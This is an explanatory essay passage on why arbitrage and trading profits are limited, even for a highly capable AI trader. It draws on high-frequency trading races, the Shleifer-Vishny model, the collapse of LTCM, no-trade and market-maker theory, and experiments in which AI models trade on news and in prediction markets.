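Even so, Makarov and Schoar were surprised by the size of the gap, because industry reports suggested that large institutions could avoid the restrictions. They concluded that too little money was available for the trade. Some traders may have stayed away because they did not trust the exchanges to keep their bitcoins safe.

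TechCentral reports that the premium began to shrink in mid-January as fears of a regulatory clampdown grew, and that selling by arbitrage traders contributed. Bitcoin was later slightly cheaper in Korea than elsewhere.

A more intelligent trader could have done more here than in the case of Palm. Korean lawyers were unsure whether the law treated a bitcoin transfer as a movement of capital or as trade in goods, so better legal analysis might have revealed a permitted route. With enough foresight, she could have set up a Korean company before the premium appeared, or recruited local partners. She might also have found something worth buying in Korea with her won. But she could not have changed the law, and she would still have needed banks and officials to let her money through. Already having Korean accounts and approvals therefore helped a firm more than superior intelligence did.

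### Races between machines

Other gaps are open to anyone with a trading account, but only the first trader to reach them makes a profit. Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim studied one example in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (2015). Futures on the S&P 500 index trade in Chicago, while shares in a fund that follows the same index trade near New York. The two prices move almost exactly together over an hour, but barely together at all over a millisecond. When the price rises in Chicago, a fast enough computer can buy the fund's shares from a market maker who has not yet raised the price.

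From 2005 to 2011, competition cut the typical duration of these gaps from 97 milliseconds to 7, but the profit from a typical gap hardly changed. Budish and colleagues estimated that all the gaps between these two products were worth about $75 million a year. They blamed the way exchanges process orders one at a time in order of arrival, which lets a trader who is slightly ahead take all the profit. They proposed that exchanges instead collect orders and match them together, for example every tenth of a second, so that traders reacting to the same news would have to compete by offering better prices.

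The advantage in these races is largely physical. The two markets are about 1,200 kilometers apart, and light takes about 4 milliseconds to travel that far through air, or 6 through glass fiber. In 2010, the company Spread Networks completed a new cable that followed a straighter route than earlier ones. It reportedly cost $300 million and cut the round trip from 16 milliseconds to 13. Microwave towers, which send signals through air, later brought the time closer to the physical minimum of about 8 milliseconds.

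Measuring all such races is difficult because ordinary market data record only successful orders. *The Race to Exploit Stock Price Differences between Exchanges*, a digest from the National Bureau of Economic Research, compares this to seeing only the winner of a race. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, solved the problem by using 2.2 billion messages between trading firms and the London Stock Exchange, including failed attempts to trade or cancel an order. The messages covered 43 trading days in autumn 2015.

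For a typical share in the FTSE 100, an index of large British companies, Aquilina and colleagues found about one race per minute. Races most often lasted between 5 and 10 millionths of a second. They made up about 20% of all trading, and six firms accounted for more than 80% of the wins and losses. An average race was worth about half a tick, the smallest amount by which a price can change. But so much trading took place in races that Aquilina and colleagues estimated their total value at about $5 billion a year across the world's share markets.

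That figure is extrapolated from one exchange in 2015 and excludes races in futures, bonds and currencies, so the true total could be quite different today. Still, the estimate is only about an eighth of what Jane Street alone earned from trading in 2025. Even an AI that won every race for shares could not keep multiplying its money this way.

Careful reasoning does not help during a race, because every competitor already knows what to do. If the price has risen in Chicago, the right response is to buy near New York, and a fixed rule is enough for that. An AI might work out whether the rise is likely to last, but a simpler machine would buy the shares first. A language model producing 100 words a second would take 10 milliseconds per word, at least a thousand times as long as the most common race in London.

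An AI could help before the race starts by designing faster chips, writing shorter programs, or finding better sites for microwave towers. The trading itself would still run on simple, fast machines. These improvements would be worth most to a firm just behind the leader, since overtaking by a millionth of a second can turn a loss into a win. However, no design can send a signal faster than light, so each improvement leaves less time to save. An AI could also try to predict the rise in Chicago instead of racing to react to it, but it would need information that current prices did not already reflect.

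Traders who never enter a race still pay part of its cost. Market makers lose money when faster firms trade against their outdated prices, so they charge everyone a wider spread. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that this acts as a tax of about 0.005% on trading. A portfolio that trades 75 times its own value each year, like the one in the earlier example, would lose nearly 0.4% a year to such a tax.

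## Capital, and the risk that a mispricing grows

A trader who can afford the costs and find shares to borrow still has to hold her position until the price corrects, and the mispricing may grow before then. Shleifer and Vishny (1997), in *The Limits of Arbitrage*, illustrate this with futures, contracts that fix a price today for delivery at a later date. Suppose identical contracts for German government bonds trade at 240,000 marks in London and 245,000 in Frankfurt. A trader buys in London and sells in Frankfurt. If she holds both contracts until delivery, she is certain to make 5,000 marks.

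But the exchanges require deposits totaling 6,500 marks, and they collect losses as prices move. If the Frankfurt price rises to 250,000 marks while the London price stays the same, she must pay another 5,000 marks at once. If she does not have the money, she has to close her position at a loss of 5,000 marks, even though the trade was certain to make money if she held it to the end.

### A model with three dates

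Shleifer and Vishny modeled arbitrageurs, the traders who bet against a mispricing. In their model, arbitrageurs know exactly what an asset is worth, but they buy it with money from outside investors and can run short. At date 1, pessimistic noise traders spend too little on the asset. At date 2, the noise traders either recover or become more pessimistic. At date 3, everyone learns the true value and the price equals it.

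There is one unit of the asset, so its price equals the total amount that people spend on it:

**p₁ = V − S₁ + D₁**

**p₂ = V − S₂ + F₂**

The second equation applies if the pessimism persists. The money that arbitrageurs have at date 2 depends on their results since date 1:

**F₂ = F₁ − a × D₁ × (1 − p₂/p₁)**

- V is the true value, and p₁ and p₂ are the prices at dates 1 and 2.
- S₁ and S₂ measure pessimism. They are the amounts by which noise traders' spending falls short of V.
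- F₁ and F₂ are the sums that arbitrageurs control at each date, including what they can borrow.
- D₁ is the amount they invest at date 1. They keep the rest in cash. At date 2 they invest everything, because the price is then certain to rise.
- 1 − p₂/p₁ is the fraction by which the price falls, so D₁ × (1 − p₂/p₁) is the arbitrageurs' loss.
- a measures how investors react to that loss. If a is 1, they leave the remaining money where it is. If a is above 1, they withdraw some of it.

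In the paper's numerical example, scaled up so that the asset is worth $100, arbitrageurs start with $20. Noise traders spend $30 less than the asset is worth at date 1, and $40 less at date 2 if their pessimism deepens. Investors withdraw a further 20 cents for each dollar lost, so a is 1.2. If the chance of deeper pessimism is below 35%, arbitrageurs invest all $20 at date 1, and the price is $100 − $30 + $20 = $90.

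If pessimism deepens, arbitrageurs lose money and investors withdraw some of what remains. With less money, arbitrageurs support the price less, which adds to their losses. Solving the two date-2 equations together shows that this process stops at a price of $76.36. Arbitrageurs then have $16.36, having lost $3.03 on the asset and another $0.61 to withdrawals. The table applies the same equations to other reactions by investors, assuming arbitrageurs still invest everything at date 1.

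| Investors' reaction to losses | Arbitrageurs' money at date 2 | Price at date 2 | Change in arbitrageurs' holdings | Return from date 2 to date 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace them (a = 0) | $20.00 | $80.00 | +12.5% | 25% |
| Leave the rest invested (a = 1) | $17.14 | $77.14 | none | 30% |
| Withdraw 20 cents per dollar lost (a = 1.2) | $16.36 | $76.36 | −3.6% | 31% |
| Withdraw $1 per dollar lost (a = 2) | $12.00 | $72.00 | −25% | 39% |

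Most of the mispricing in the example comes from a shortage of capital. Even if investors replace every loss, $20 of capital cannot offset $40 of pessimism. Withdrawals add little to the mispricing at the paper's value of a, but they make arbitrageurs sell the asset as it gets cheaper instead of buying more.

### Why arbitrage is weakest when the mispricing is largest

Someone who buys at date 1 and holds until date 3 earns 11%, while someone who buys at date 2, after pessimism has deepened, earns 31%. An arbitrageur with unlimited money would therefore buy most at date 2. The arbitrageurs in the example sell then instead, because they have already spent their money on the same bet at a higher price. Each extra dollar of pessimism lowers the price by about $1.36, because it also reduces what arbitrageurs can spend.

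Investors who withdraw may be acting reasonably. Arbitrageurs keep their strategies secret to prevent imitation, and investors could not easily judge a strategy even if they knew it. A loss may be due to bad luck, greater pessimism among noise traders, or the manager's incompetence. Investors would have reason to invest more if noise traders had become more pessimistic, and to leave if the manager were incompetent, but they cannot tell which is true from the loss alone.

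Arbitrageurs who expect this can hold some money back. If the chance of deeper pessimism is 50%, they invest only $17.43 at date 1. The price is then $87.43 instead of $90, so the initial mispricing is larger. But if pessimism deepens, they have $17.66 to spend and can buy more of the asset.

Real funds may have more room than the model allows. Many hold several unrelated positions, their investors may take time to leave, and other traders may step in to buy what they sell. Shleifer and Vishny reply that lenders often demand repayment immediately when a borrower's assets lose value, and that outsiders rarely have the knowledge to replace specialists in a crisis. They cite American bank shares in 1990 and 1991, which many funds specializing in cheap shares bought as prices fell. Many of these funds lost most of their investors' money and had to sell before the shares recovered strongly. But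 they do not claim that withdrawals always make prices less accurate. If a price recovers gradually, the first gains can attract new money that speeds up the recovery.

Noise-trader risk is the danger that noise traders will push a price even further from value. In *Noise Trader Risk in Financial Markets* (1990), J. Bradford De Long, Andrei Shleifer, Lawrence Summers and Robert Waldmann showed that this risk can keep prices away from value even if the asset's payments are certain, because a trader who may have to sell early does not know what noise traders will think by then. In their model, arbitrageurs generally bet more as a mispricing grows. Shleifer and Vishny later used a model to explain why arbitrageurs may bet less when the money belongs to someone else.

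Arbitrageurs in the 1997 model know the asset's value perfectly, so better analysis would not help them. A trader who could predict the noise traders' mood would earn 31% instead of 11% by waiting until date 2. Intelligence might improve such predictions, but only to a limited extent, because they are about what other people will think later.

### Long-Term Capital Management

The hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM) nearly collapsed in 1998 through a process much like this one. John Meriwether, whom many considered the best bond trader of his generation, ran it with colleagues including the economists Robert Merton and Myron Scholes. MacKenzie, in *Arbitrage*, reconstructs its history from interviews with its partners and other traders. The fund began trading in 1994 and returned 42.8% after fees in 1995 and 40.8% in 1996. Many of the price gaps it traded on were tiny, so it borrowed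 heavily to make them worthwhile. In August 1997, it held $126 billion of assets but only $6.7 billion of its own capital.

One of LTCM's trades involved Royal Dutch and Shell Transport, two companies that had divided the income of a single business in a fixed 60:40 ratio since 1907. Their share prices should have kept a matching ratio, but in 1997 Royal Dutch was about 8% too expensive by this measure. LTCM sold Royal Dutch short and bought Shell, expecting a change in British tax law to remove much of the reason for the gap.

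Suppose a trader bought $100 million of Shell shares and sold short the equivalent holding of Royal Dutch for $108 million. During the crisis of 1998 the premium rose above 17%. If Shell's price had stayed the same, she would have been about $9 million behind. By the spring of 2001 the premium had disappeared, and she would have been $8 million ahead before financing costs.

The crisis began on August 17, 1998, when Russia defaulted on its ruble debt and devalued its currency. Investors around the world rushed into safe, easily sold assets. LTCM had typically sold such assets short and bought similar but less popular ones, so it lost on both sides. Many banks and other hedge funds had copied its trades. LTCM had assumed that traders would buy when the price gaps widened, but most sold to limit their losses, which widened the gaps further. The fund lost 44% of its capital in August.

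LTCM had spread its money over trades with little in common, which should have made a loss of this size extremely unlikely. The correlations between its positions had typically been 0.1 or less, and to be safe it assumed about 0.3 in its risk calculations. In the crisis, the correlations rose to about 0.7. If a fund holds 20 equal positions with a volatility of 10% each, its overall volatility is 3.8% at a correlation of 0.1, 5.8% at 0.3 and 8.5% at 0.7.

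The fund's investors had agreed to leave their money in for at least three years, so they could not withdraw it the way investors do in Shleifer and Vishny's model. On September 2, Meriwether wrote to them that the opportunities were among the best LTCM had ever seen, and invited them to invest more. The letter was on the internet within minutes, and other firms began to fear that the fund would fail.

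These fears cost LTCM money directly. Its contracts required it to hand over collateral (assets that protect the other party against default) whenever prices moved against it. Because there was little trading, banks could choose from a wide range of plausible prices when calculating how much LTCM owed. A bank that expected the fund to fail had an incentive to choose a price that brought in more collateral. LTCM lost about $1 billion this way on its contracts tied to stock-market volatility alone, nearly half of its losses in September. Fourteen banks then put in $3.6 billion and took 90% of the fund. The original owners kept $400 million, about a tenth of what their holdings had recently been worth.

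LTCM was right that the Royal Dutch premium would vanish, but it could not hold the trade long enough to benefit. It would almost certainly have survived if it had borrowed much less, but MacKenzie points out that such trades usually return very little without borrowing. A cleverer fund might have noticed how many others held the same positions, but it would still have had to choose between small profits and the risk of ruin.

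### Trading on tomorrow's front page

Victor Haghani, one of LTCM's principals, later tested how much people could earn from knowing the news in advance. *When a Crystal Ball Isn't Enough to Make You Rich* (2024) describes the experiment, which he ran with James White at their investment firm, Elm Wealth. They gave 118 young adults with training in finance $50 each and showed them 15 front pages of the *Wall Street Journal*, one from each year from 2008 to 2022, with the market movements blacked out. For each page, players could bet on the S&P 500 and on 30-year US government bonds, at prices from before the reported events. They could bet up to 50 times their money on each, and could keep their winnings up to a total of $100.

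About 45% of the players lost money, and 16% lost everything. The average player finished with $51.62. Players predicted the direction of prices correctly in only 51.5% of their trades, partly because markets often react to news in unexpected ways. A strong employment report, for example, can lower share prices if it leads investors to expect higher interest rates.

The players also sized their bets badly. On about 30% of the days they traded, they bet more than 20 times their money, so a 5% move in the wrong direction could ruin them. They did not bet more on days when they were more likely to be right. Elm Wealth calculates that if they had always bet six times their money on shares and eight times on bonds, their average gain would have risen from 3% to 10% and nobody would have gone bust. Better sizing could not, however, have made weak forecasts very profitable.

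Five highly successful professional traders also played. They were right 63% of the time, skipped about a third of the opportunities and bet heavily when they felt confident. All five made money, with an average gain of 130% and a median of 60%. The group was tiny, and the stakes were too small to show how anyone would behave with their life savings. Still, the results suggest that skill helps both in reading the news and in deciding how much to bet.

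Six people who played on the firm's website repeated the game until they had learned how prices moved on each day, then bet the maximum every time and multiplied their starting money by 70,575. To do this, they had to know the prices as well as the news, and be able to place any order without moving prices.

Elm Wealth repeated the test with AI models in *Do AIs Make Good Traders, and Do They Make Good Traders Better?* (2026). The models started with $1 million of play money and were told to bet like a typical wealthy, middle-aged investor whose whole financial wealth was at stake. The table shows the results for the high-reasoning versions of three models, before and after they read Haghani and White's book about how much to invest.

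| Model | Correct trades | Daily volatility | Average final wealth | Daily volatility after reading | Average final wealth after reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 67.9% | 19.5% | $3.34 million | 4.8% | $1.37 million |
| ChatGPT | 62.6% | 27.0% | $2.76 million | 4.1% | $1.20 million |
| Gemini | 55.3% | 53.3% | $0.53 million | 9.9% | $1.30 million |

Gemini at first bet so much that it lost money despite having an edge, like Kelly's gambler when she overestimates her hit rate. Its daily return averaged 8.3%, with a standard deviation of 53.3%. Such large swings slow compounding, because a 50% loss takes a 100% gain to recover. The growth rate is roughly the average return minus half the variance, or 0.083 − 0.533²/2, which is about −6% a day. Over 15 days, that turns $1 million into about $400,000. After reading the book, Gemini predicted prices about as well as before but bet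 much less, and it made a profit.

All the models that Elm Wealth tested could explain the Kelly rule when asked to bet on a biased coin, but they did not apply that reasoning to shares and bonds. A more capable agent could avoid this mistake. The results are less reliable as a measure of forecasting skill, because the models played the same 15 days ten times and their training data probably describe many of the events. Elm Wealth told them not to use market data and checked most of their reasoning, but some may still have had a vague memory of what markets did.

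### Knowing the winners five years ahead

Alpha Architect's *Even God Would Get Fired as an Active Investor* describes a thought experiment in which an investor has perfect knowledge of five-year returns. At the start of 1927, the investor looks at the 500 largest American companies and buys the 10% whose shares will do best over the next five years. The investor repeats this every five years until the end of 2016.

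The portfolio earned about 29% a year before costs. But it lost 76% of its value between August 1929 and May 1932, even though every company in it was among the best performers of its period. A second version also sold short the tenth of companies that would do worst. It earned 46% a year, but at one point it fell 47% from its peak. Several times it trailed the S&P 500 by 50 percentage points or more over a year.

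BloombergQuint's *The Perfect Bull Market Portfolio Might Have Blown Up Your Firm* reports a similar exercise for a decade of generally rising prices. The perfect portfolio still fell more than 22% at one point, six percentage points more than the index's largest fall.

These falls would have tested any investor who did not know that the forecasts were perfect. In Shleifer and Vishny's terms, a fund could know the value at date 3 and still lose its clients at date 2. An investor who had borrowed to double her stake in the first portfolio in August 1929 would also have lost everything before the recovery began.

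Although the title refers to God, the imaginary investor knows only where each share will end up after five years. A trader who also knew the path prices would take could have stayed out of the market until 1932. Alpha Architect manages money for clients and has an interest in persuading them to be patient. It acknowledges that capacity would limit such returns in practice.

### Slow bets on large mispricings

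Large mispricings that take years to correct are especially hard on traders with limited capital. A dispute about AI and interest rates offers a possible example. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum using figures up to the end of 2022, argued that bond markets did not expect AI to transform the economy soon. Their argument rests on a standard formula for the real interest rate, which is the rate after inflation:

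**r = ρ + σg**

- r is the real interest rate.
- ρ measures how much people prefer money now to money later. It includes the chance that they will not live to spend it.
- g is the expected growth rate of the economy.
- σ measures how strongly people want to keep their spending even over time.

People have less reason to save if they expect AI to make them much richer or to kill them, so less money is available to borrow and interest rates rise. With ρ at 1% and σ at 1, an increase in expected growth from 2% to 30% would raise the real rate from 3% to 31%. The actual rate on 30-year American bonds was 1.6%.

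Chow and colleagues concluded that either transformative AI was probably far off or markets were badly wrong. They estimated that if markets were wrong, at least $1 trillion was available in American government bonds alone.

1. Under one published forecast of when transformative AI would arrive, 30-year real rates should have been about 3 percentage points higher.
2. The average bond loses about 4% of its value for each percentage point that rates rise, so a rise of 3 points would reduce the value of $17 trillion of bonds by 12%, or about $2 trillion.
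3. Bonds with more than ten years left account for about 55% of this sensitivity. If only their rates rose, the loss would be a little over $1 trillion.

This is the amount bondholders would lose, which is much more than a trader could expect to make. To collect all of it, she would have to sell short every long-term bond at the original price, but her sales would push up interest rates long before she finished.

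One commenter on the post objected that prices can reflect a belief only if the people who hold it control enough money. The commenter argued that traders had thought a lot about companies' revenues but hardly at all about AI's effect on interest rates, and that an occasional trader who bet everything on such a theory would barely move prices. Another commenter said that nobody at Jane Street uses the firm's money for interest-rate bets that might take years to pay off, and that an employee who wanted to make one would have to leave and raise at least hundreds of millions of dollars.

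Others doubted that so few investors had considered the possibility, given how much attention AI was getting and how much money they could make by being right. This is a fair reply to the claim that nobody had thought about it, but it does not explain how investors who had thought about it could have held a large enough position for long enough.

The wait could be very expensive. A bond fund with a sensitivity of 20 falls by about 60% if rates rise by 3 percentage points. But if rates first fall by 1 point, the fund rises by about 20%, and a short seller whose position is five times her own money loses everything. Real rates rose by about 2 points in 2022 alone, which Chow and colleagues attributed mainly to inflation, war and monetary policy. A fall of that size would have ruined her even if she was right about AI.

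Chow and colleagues acknowledge that a trader might not be able to keep the position open until the market corrects, and that the bet pays nothing if AI kills everyone before prices react. A commenter added that even a winner might have only a few years of normal life left to enjoy the money. For these reasons, low interest rates are weaker evidence about AI than they would be if the bet paid off within a month. But these reasons do not show that the market was wrong. A laboratory that had secretly built a transformative system would be better placed than other traders, because it would know the system existed and could choose when to reveal it.

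Prices can also stay wrong when the outcome is nearly certain, because a correct bet ties up money. In a prediction market, traders buy contracts that pay $1 if an event happens, or $1 if it does not. Suppose an event has almost no chance of happening in the next four years, but a contract that pays if it happens costs 8 cents. A trader can buy the opposite contract for 92 cents and collect $1 after four years. Her return is 2.1% a year, so if government bonds pay 4%, she would earn more by buying bonds.

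She would prefer the contract only if it cost less than about 85 cents, so the market could imply a chance of up to 15% for an event that every informed trader considers practically impossible. Because that price is reasonable for an investment, even though it is wrong as a probability, a superhuman forecaster would have no more reason to correct it than anyone else. If the exchange paid interest on money held in contracts, most of the gap between the price and the true probability should close.

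### An AI with its own money

An AI that traded only its owner's money would have no outside investors to satisfy. In Shleifer and Vishny's example, it could buy at $90, hold through the fall to $76.36, and collect $100 at date 3. This is an advantage over most funds, especially if its reasons for trading are hard to explain. But without borrowing, it would earn only 11%.

Suppose the AI borrows enough to invest seven times its own money. If the price goes straight from $90 to $100, it makes 78%. If the price first falls to $76.36, it loses about 106% of its own money and has nothing left when the price recovers. Before that point, its lenders would make a margin call, demanding more collateral because of the loss, and would sell its position if it could not pay. Demands for collateral brought down LTCM even though it was protected from withdrawals for three years.

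Better knowledge would help the AI choose how much to borrow, but the worst temporary loss would still limit the amount. For each $100 million of Shell shares in the earlier example, a trader needed at least $9 million of her own to survive 1998. The trade eventually paid $8 million, so she could earn at most 89% over about four years, or 17% a year, before financing costs. She could have earned much more by waiting for the premium to peak, but only if she had foreseen how far other traders' panic would push it. Flash loans, which are cryptocurrency loans that need no collateral, do not help here because borrowers must repay them within a single transaction.

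Starting capital also matters. A trader who begins with $1 million and doubles it every five years has only $16 million after twenty. An AI would therefore do better to begin with fast trades, which compound money quickly but can absorb only a limited amount, and move into slower ones as its account grew. Its percentage returns would probably fall as it did so. If its owner supplied billions of dollars, the AI could skip the early stage, but it would still have to wait for the slow trades to pay off.

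A long record of success would make borrowing easier. Shleifer and Vishny expect established funds to earn more than new ones over time, because investors are less likely to leave an established fund after a loss, which lets it buy when prices are furthest from value. A well-known trading AI could gain the same advantage with its lenders, but the secret AI that Mollick imagined could not, because it would have to reveal its record to reassure them.

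## How other traders respond

Lenders would have more confidence in an AI with a record of success, but other traders would be warier of trading with it. If they know that the AI buys only when a share is too cheap, its offer to buy gives them a reason not to sell.

### Why anyone would trade with a better trader

Milgrom and Stokey (1982), in *Information, Trade and Common Knowledge*, proved that under certain conditions, traders never agree to a trade whose only purpose is to profit from private information. Their result, known as the no-trade theorem, rests on four assumptions:

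- The traders have already made every trade that would benefit them for other reasons, such as sharing risk.
- None of them likes risk for its own sake.
- They agree on how to interpret evidence. They may disagree about whether a drug works, but they agree on how likely each trial result would be if it did.
- It is common knowledge that everyone finds the proposed trade acceptable. Everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on.

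The proof works by contradiction. Suppose private news made a trade attractive to everyone. The traders could have agreed beforehand to make that trade whenever the news arrived, and all would have been better off. But the first assumption rules out any such improvement. At best, then, everyone is indifferent to the trade, and traders who strictly dislike risk do not trade.

Milgrom and Stokey give a numerical example that can be applied to a $1 bet on a share price between two traders, Ann and Ben. Ann wins if the price rises, and Ben wins if it falls. One of five news items is true, and each trader can only partly work out which.

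| News item | Chance that it is the true one | Chance of a rise if it is true | What Ann knows | What Ben knows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 80% | 1 or 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 20% | 25% | 1 or 2 | 2 or 3 |
| 3 | 10% | 50% | 3 or 4 | 2 or 3 |
| 4 | 20% | 75% | 3 or 4 | 4 or 5 |
| 5 | 25% | 20% | 5 | 4 or 5 |

Suppose item 3 is true. From what Ann knows, the chance of a rise is two thirds. From what Ben knows, the chance of a fall is two thirds. Both expect to win, so they bet. If they reason further, the bet falls apart:

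1. Ben would refuse if he knew that item 1 was true. So if Ann has narrowed the news to 1 or 2 and Ben accepts, item 2 must be true, and Ann will probably lose. She therefore refuses whenever she knows "1 or 2".
2. Ann would refuse if she knew that item 5 was true. By the same reasoning, Ben refuses whenever he knows "4 or 5".
3. Ann, who knows "3 or 4", now realizes that Ben would refuse under item 4. The bet can go ahead only under item 3, when the odds are even. If she dislikes risk even slightly, she refuses, and so does Ben.

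The economist Milton Harris called this the Groucho Marx theorem, after the comedian who would not join any club that would have him as a member. Milgrom and Stokey argue that a trader with new information is never too small to affect the price, because other people learn from her attempt to trade. Earlier economists had argued that she could trade profitably on private information because one person's orders are too small to affect the price.

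The economics blog Uneasy Money objects that the theorem, taken literally, implies that private information is never valuable, which is obviously false. It argues that the theorem would work better as an argument against the assumption that traders are so rational. Milgrom and Stokey themselves acknowledge that the implication is troubling. *Learning and Belief Based Trade* suggests that the usual assumptions about shared beliefs may be too strong for people who are still learning how others behave.

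The assumptions do show who would keep trading with a superior AI. Airlines, for example, would still buy protection against higher fuel prices. Others may interpret the same evidence differently, or fail to reason as far as Ann and Ben eventually did. Many would not know that they were trading with the AI.

### How market makers protect themselves

Market makers cannot simply refuse to deal with better-informed traders, because they usually do not know who is placing an order. *Dynamic Adverse Selection and Liquidity* (2022) quotes an older description that says market makers survive only by gaining more from customers who need to trade than they lose to better-informed ones.

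Glosten and Milgrom (1985), in *Bid, Ask and Transaction Prices in a Specialist Market*, modeled how this works. Anonymous customers arrive one at a time, and each can buy one share, sell one share or leave. Competition forces the market maker to break even on average. He therefore sells at his best estimate of the share's value given that the next customer wants to buy, and buys at his best estimate given that the next customer wants to sell. Glosten and Milgrom note that the informed customers need not have inside information and may just be especially skilled at analyzing public information, as a superior AI would be.

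Suppose a share is worth either $110 or $90, with equal probability. Informed customers know which value is correct, and everyone else buys or sells at random. If a fraction q of customers is informed, the market maker sells at 100 + 10q dollars and buys at 100 − 10q.

| Informed customers | Market maker sells at | Market maker buys at | Profit per informed customer | Total informed profit per 100 customers |
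|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $100.10 | $99.90 | $9.90 | $9.90 |
| 10% | $101 | $99 | $9 | $90 |
| 50% | $105 | $95 | $5 | $250 |
| 90% | $109 | $91 | $1 | $90 |
| 100% | $110 | $90 | $0 | $0 |

An AI that places few of the orders pays almost no spread. The spread widens as the AI's share of trading grows, and once that share exceeds half, the AI's total profit falls. If the market maker could identify the AI, he would offer it the prices in the last row, and it could not make a profit.

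The table assumes that uninformed customers keep trading at any price. Suppose instead that they all leave once trading costs them more than $2 a share. If 25% of customers are informed, the market maker would have to charge $2.50 to break even. The uninformed customers would then leave, and he could not trade with the informed ones at any price without a loss. Glosten and Milgrom show that a market can shut down in this way and that the shutdown can sustain itself, because without trades the information never reaches prices. The market stays closed until the informed traders leave or their information comes out by another route.

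Each trade also reveals part of what the informed customers know. If 10% of customers are informed, each purchase multiplies the odds that the share is worth $110 by 11/9. Once purchases outnumber sales by 23, the market maker is about 99% sure of the higher value and has raised his prices to match.

How much a superior trader can earn depends largely on anonymity and noise traders. On a public exchange, an AI could hide its orders by splitting them and mixing them with everyone else's. But market makers try to separate informed customers from uninformed ones. In the United States, they pay brokers for the right to fill small investors' orders, which are less likely to be informed. This leaves fewer orders on the public exchanges for an AI to hide among.

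### What research has to earn

Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz originated the argument that some mispricing must remain because research costs money. In *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (1980), they calculated how inaccurate prices must stay.

In their model, investors choose whether to pay for research or to learn what they can from the price for free. Noise trading prevents the price from revealing everything. Investors go on buying research until its benefit equals its cost:

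**c = (1/2γ) × ln(V₁/V₂)**

- c is the cost of the research.
- γ is the investors' risk aversion.
- V₁ is the variance of the asset's payoff for someone who sees only the price.
- V₂ is the variance for someone who has also done the research.

The right-hand side has the same form as Shimao's value of extra computation. If γ is 2 and research costs 0.05 in the model's units of money, V₁ is about 22% higher than V₂. If better technology reduces everyone's research cost to 0.01, the gap shrinks to about 4%. More noise trading does not widen the gap, because it attracts more researchers until prices are in the end as accurate as before.

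A trader whose research costs less than other investors' research can earn a surplus. Investors stop doing research when its benefit falls to their own cost. If they pay 0.05 and an AI can do the same research for 0.01, the AI keeps the difference of 0.04. If the other investors obtain the same AI, prices become more accurate and the surplus disappears.

### Copying a profitable strategy

In *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?* (2016), David McLean and Jeffrey Pontiff measured how quickly such advantages fade. They collected 97 characteristics that academic studies had found to predict which shares would do well. They compared the returns from trading on each one during the period the original study covered with the returns from then until publication and after publication.

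McLean and Pontiff found that returns on published trading strategies were 26% lower after the original study period ended but before publication, and 58% lower after publication. A strategy that earned 10% a year in the original data would have earned about 7.4% before other investors could read about it and 4.2% afterwards. The first drop gives an upper limit on how much of the original result was luck. McLean and Pontiff attribute the remaining 32 percentage points to investors who learned of the strategies and traded on them. Returns stayed higher for strategies that relied on shares that were risky or hard to trade, which fits the idea that costs and risk deter imitators.

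The owner of a profitable AI would not publish its methods, but other traders could still infer them from its trades. *Why It's Hard to Solve the Market*, an essay in the finance newsletter Capital Gains, gives the example of a careless seller whose large order pushes a share down by 1%. A trader who recognizes the pattern buys when the price is down 0.5% and waits for it to recover. A second trader who notices the smaller dip can buy when the price is down 0.45%, before the first trader does. The second trader earns less per trade than the first did, and may leave the first with no profit at all.

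A trader can lower the risk of being copied by using a strategy less. In another of the essay's examples, a trader can earn $1 million a year from a signal with a 50% chance of being copied each year, or $500,000 a year with a 20% chance. If copying ends the profits, the aggressive approach lasts two years on average and earns $2 million, while the cautious one lasts five years and earns $2.5 million. Intelligence would help the trader choose, but the better option here is to leave half of each year's available profit untouched.

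Traders who act on a pattern also change the data that others learn from. Once someone buys whenever the careless seller appears, the price no longer falls by 1%, and a newcomer who studies the records sees only random movements. Capital Gains concludes that fully understanding a market would require working out what prices would have been without everyone else's strategies. An AI would also have to predict how those traders would behave under stress. In August 2007, funds that used computers to pick shares held similar positions with borrowed money, so selling spread among them, much as it had among LTCM and its imitators in 1998.

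### When every trader is an AI system

*Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (Galanis, 2026) reports an experiment at Durham University that tested how AI agents do against each other. Three language models each received £1,000 and took turns trading a contract that paid £1 if the answer to a question was yes. Each agent had only part of the information, but together they always had enough to determine the answer. They traded with an automated market maker that used the logarithmic market scoring rule, so they always had a counterparty.

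In 1,772 markets run in January 2026, Galanis compared each agent's profit with its model's score on a general index of AI capability, on which the models ranged from 7 to 46. In the September 2026 version of the paper, an agent's profit rises by £14.08 for each point of its own score and falls by £11.02 for each point of the average score in its market. That average includes the agent itself, so the two figures together imply the following:

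| Change in scores | Predicted change in the agent's profit |
|---|---|
| The agent's own score rises by 10 | +£104 |
| One rival's score rises by 10 | −£37 |
| All three scores rise by 10 | +£31 |

An agent thus gains more than three times as much from an improvement when its rivals do not share it. A shared improvement can still earn each trader a little, because better traders take more from the sponsor who funds the market maker. But even three perfect traders could together win only about £75 per market from the sponsor on average, so any further gain for one trader had to come from the others.

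These estimates are rough. Galanis used only twelve teams of agents, and eight of them were three copies of the same model. All the factors he analyzed together explained 6% of the variation in profits. The average agent lost £46 per market, and only the highest-scoring model, Gemini 3 Flash, made money on average. Trading order also mattered. After adjusting for other factors, the agent that traded first lost £58, the second lost £100, and the third gained about £20.

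In April 2026, Galanis ran another 576 markets with three newer and stronger models, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. He measured how often the final price came within 10 pence of the correct value, but did not repeat the analysis of profits. The four puzzles required increasingly complicated reasoning about what the other traders knew.

| Puzzle | Four most capable January teams | April teams |
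|---|---|---|
| Easy | 66.0% | 80.6% |
| Medium | 86.8% | 100% |
| Hard | 43.8% | 51.4% |
| Very hard | 22.2% | 16.7% |

The hardest puzzle has three yes-or-no facts, and the contract pays only if exactly two are "yes". All three are "yes", but each agent knows only two of them. The first agent cannot tell whether the contract will pay, so it should set the price at 50 pence. The second should leave the price there. The third can then work out its missing fact, because if that fact had been "no", the second agent would have raised the price to £1. The third should therefore cut the price to zero.

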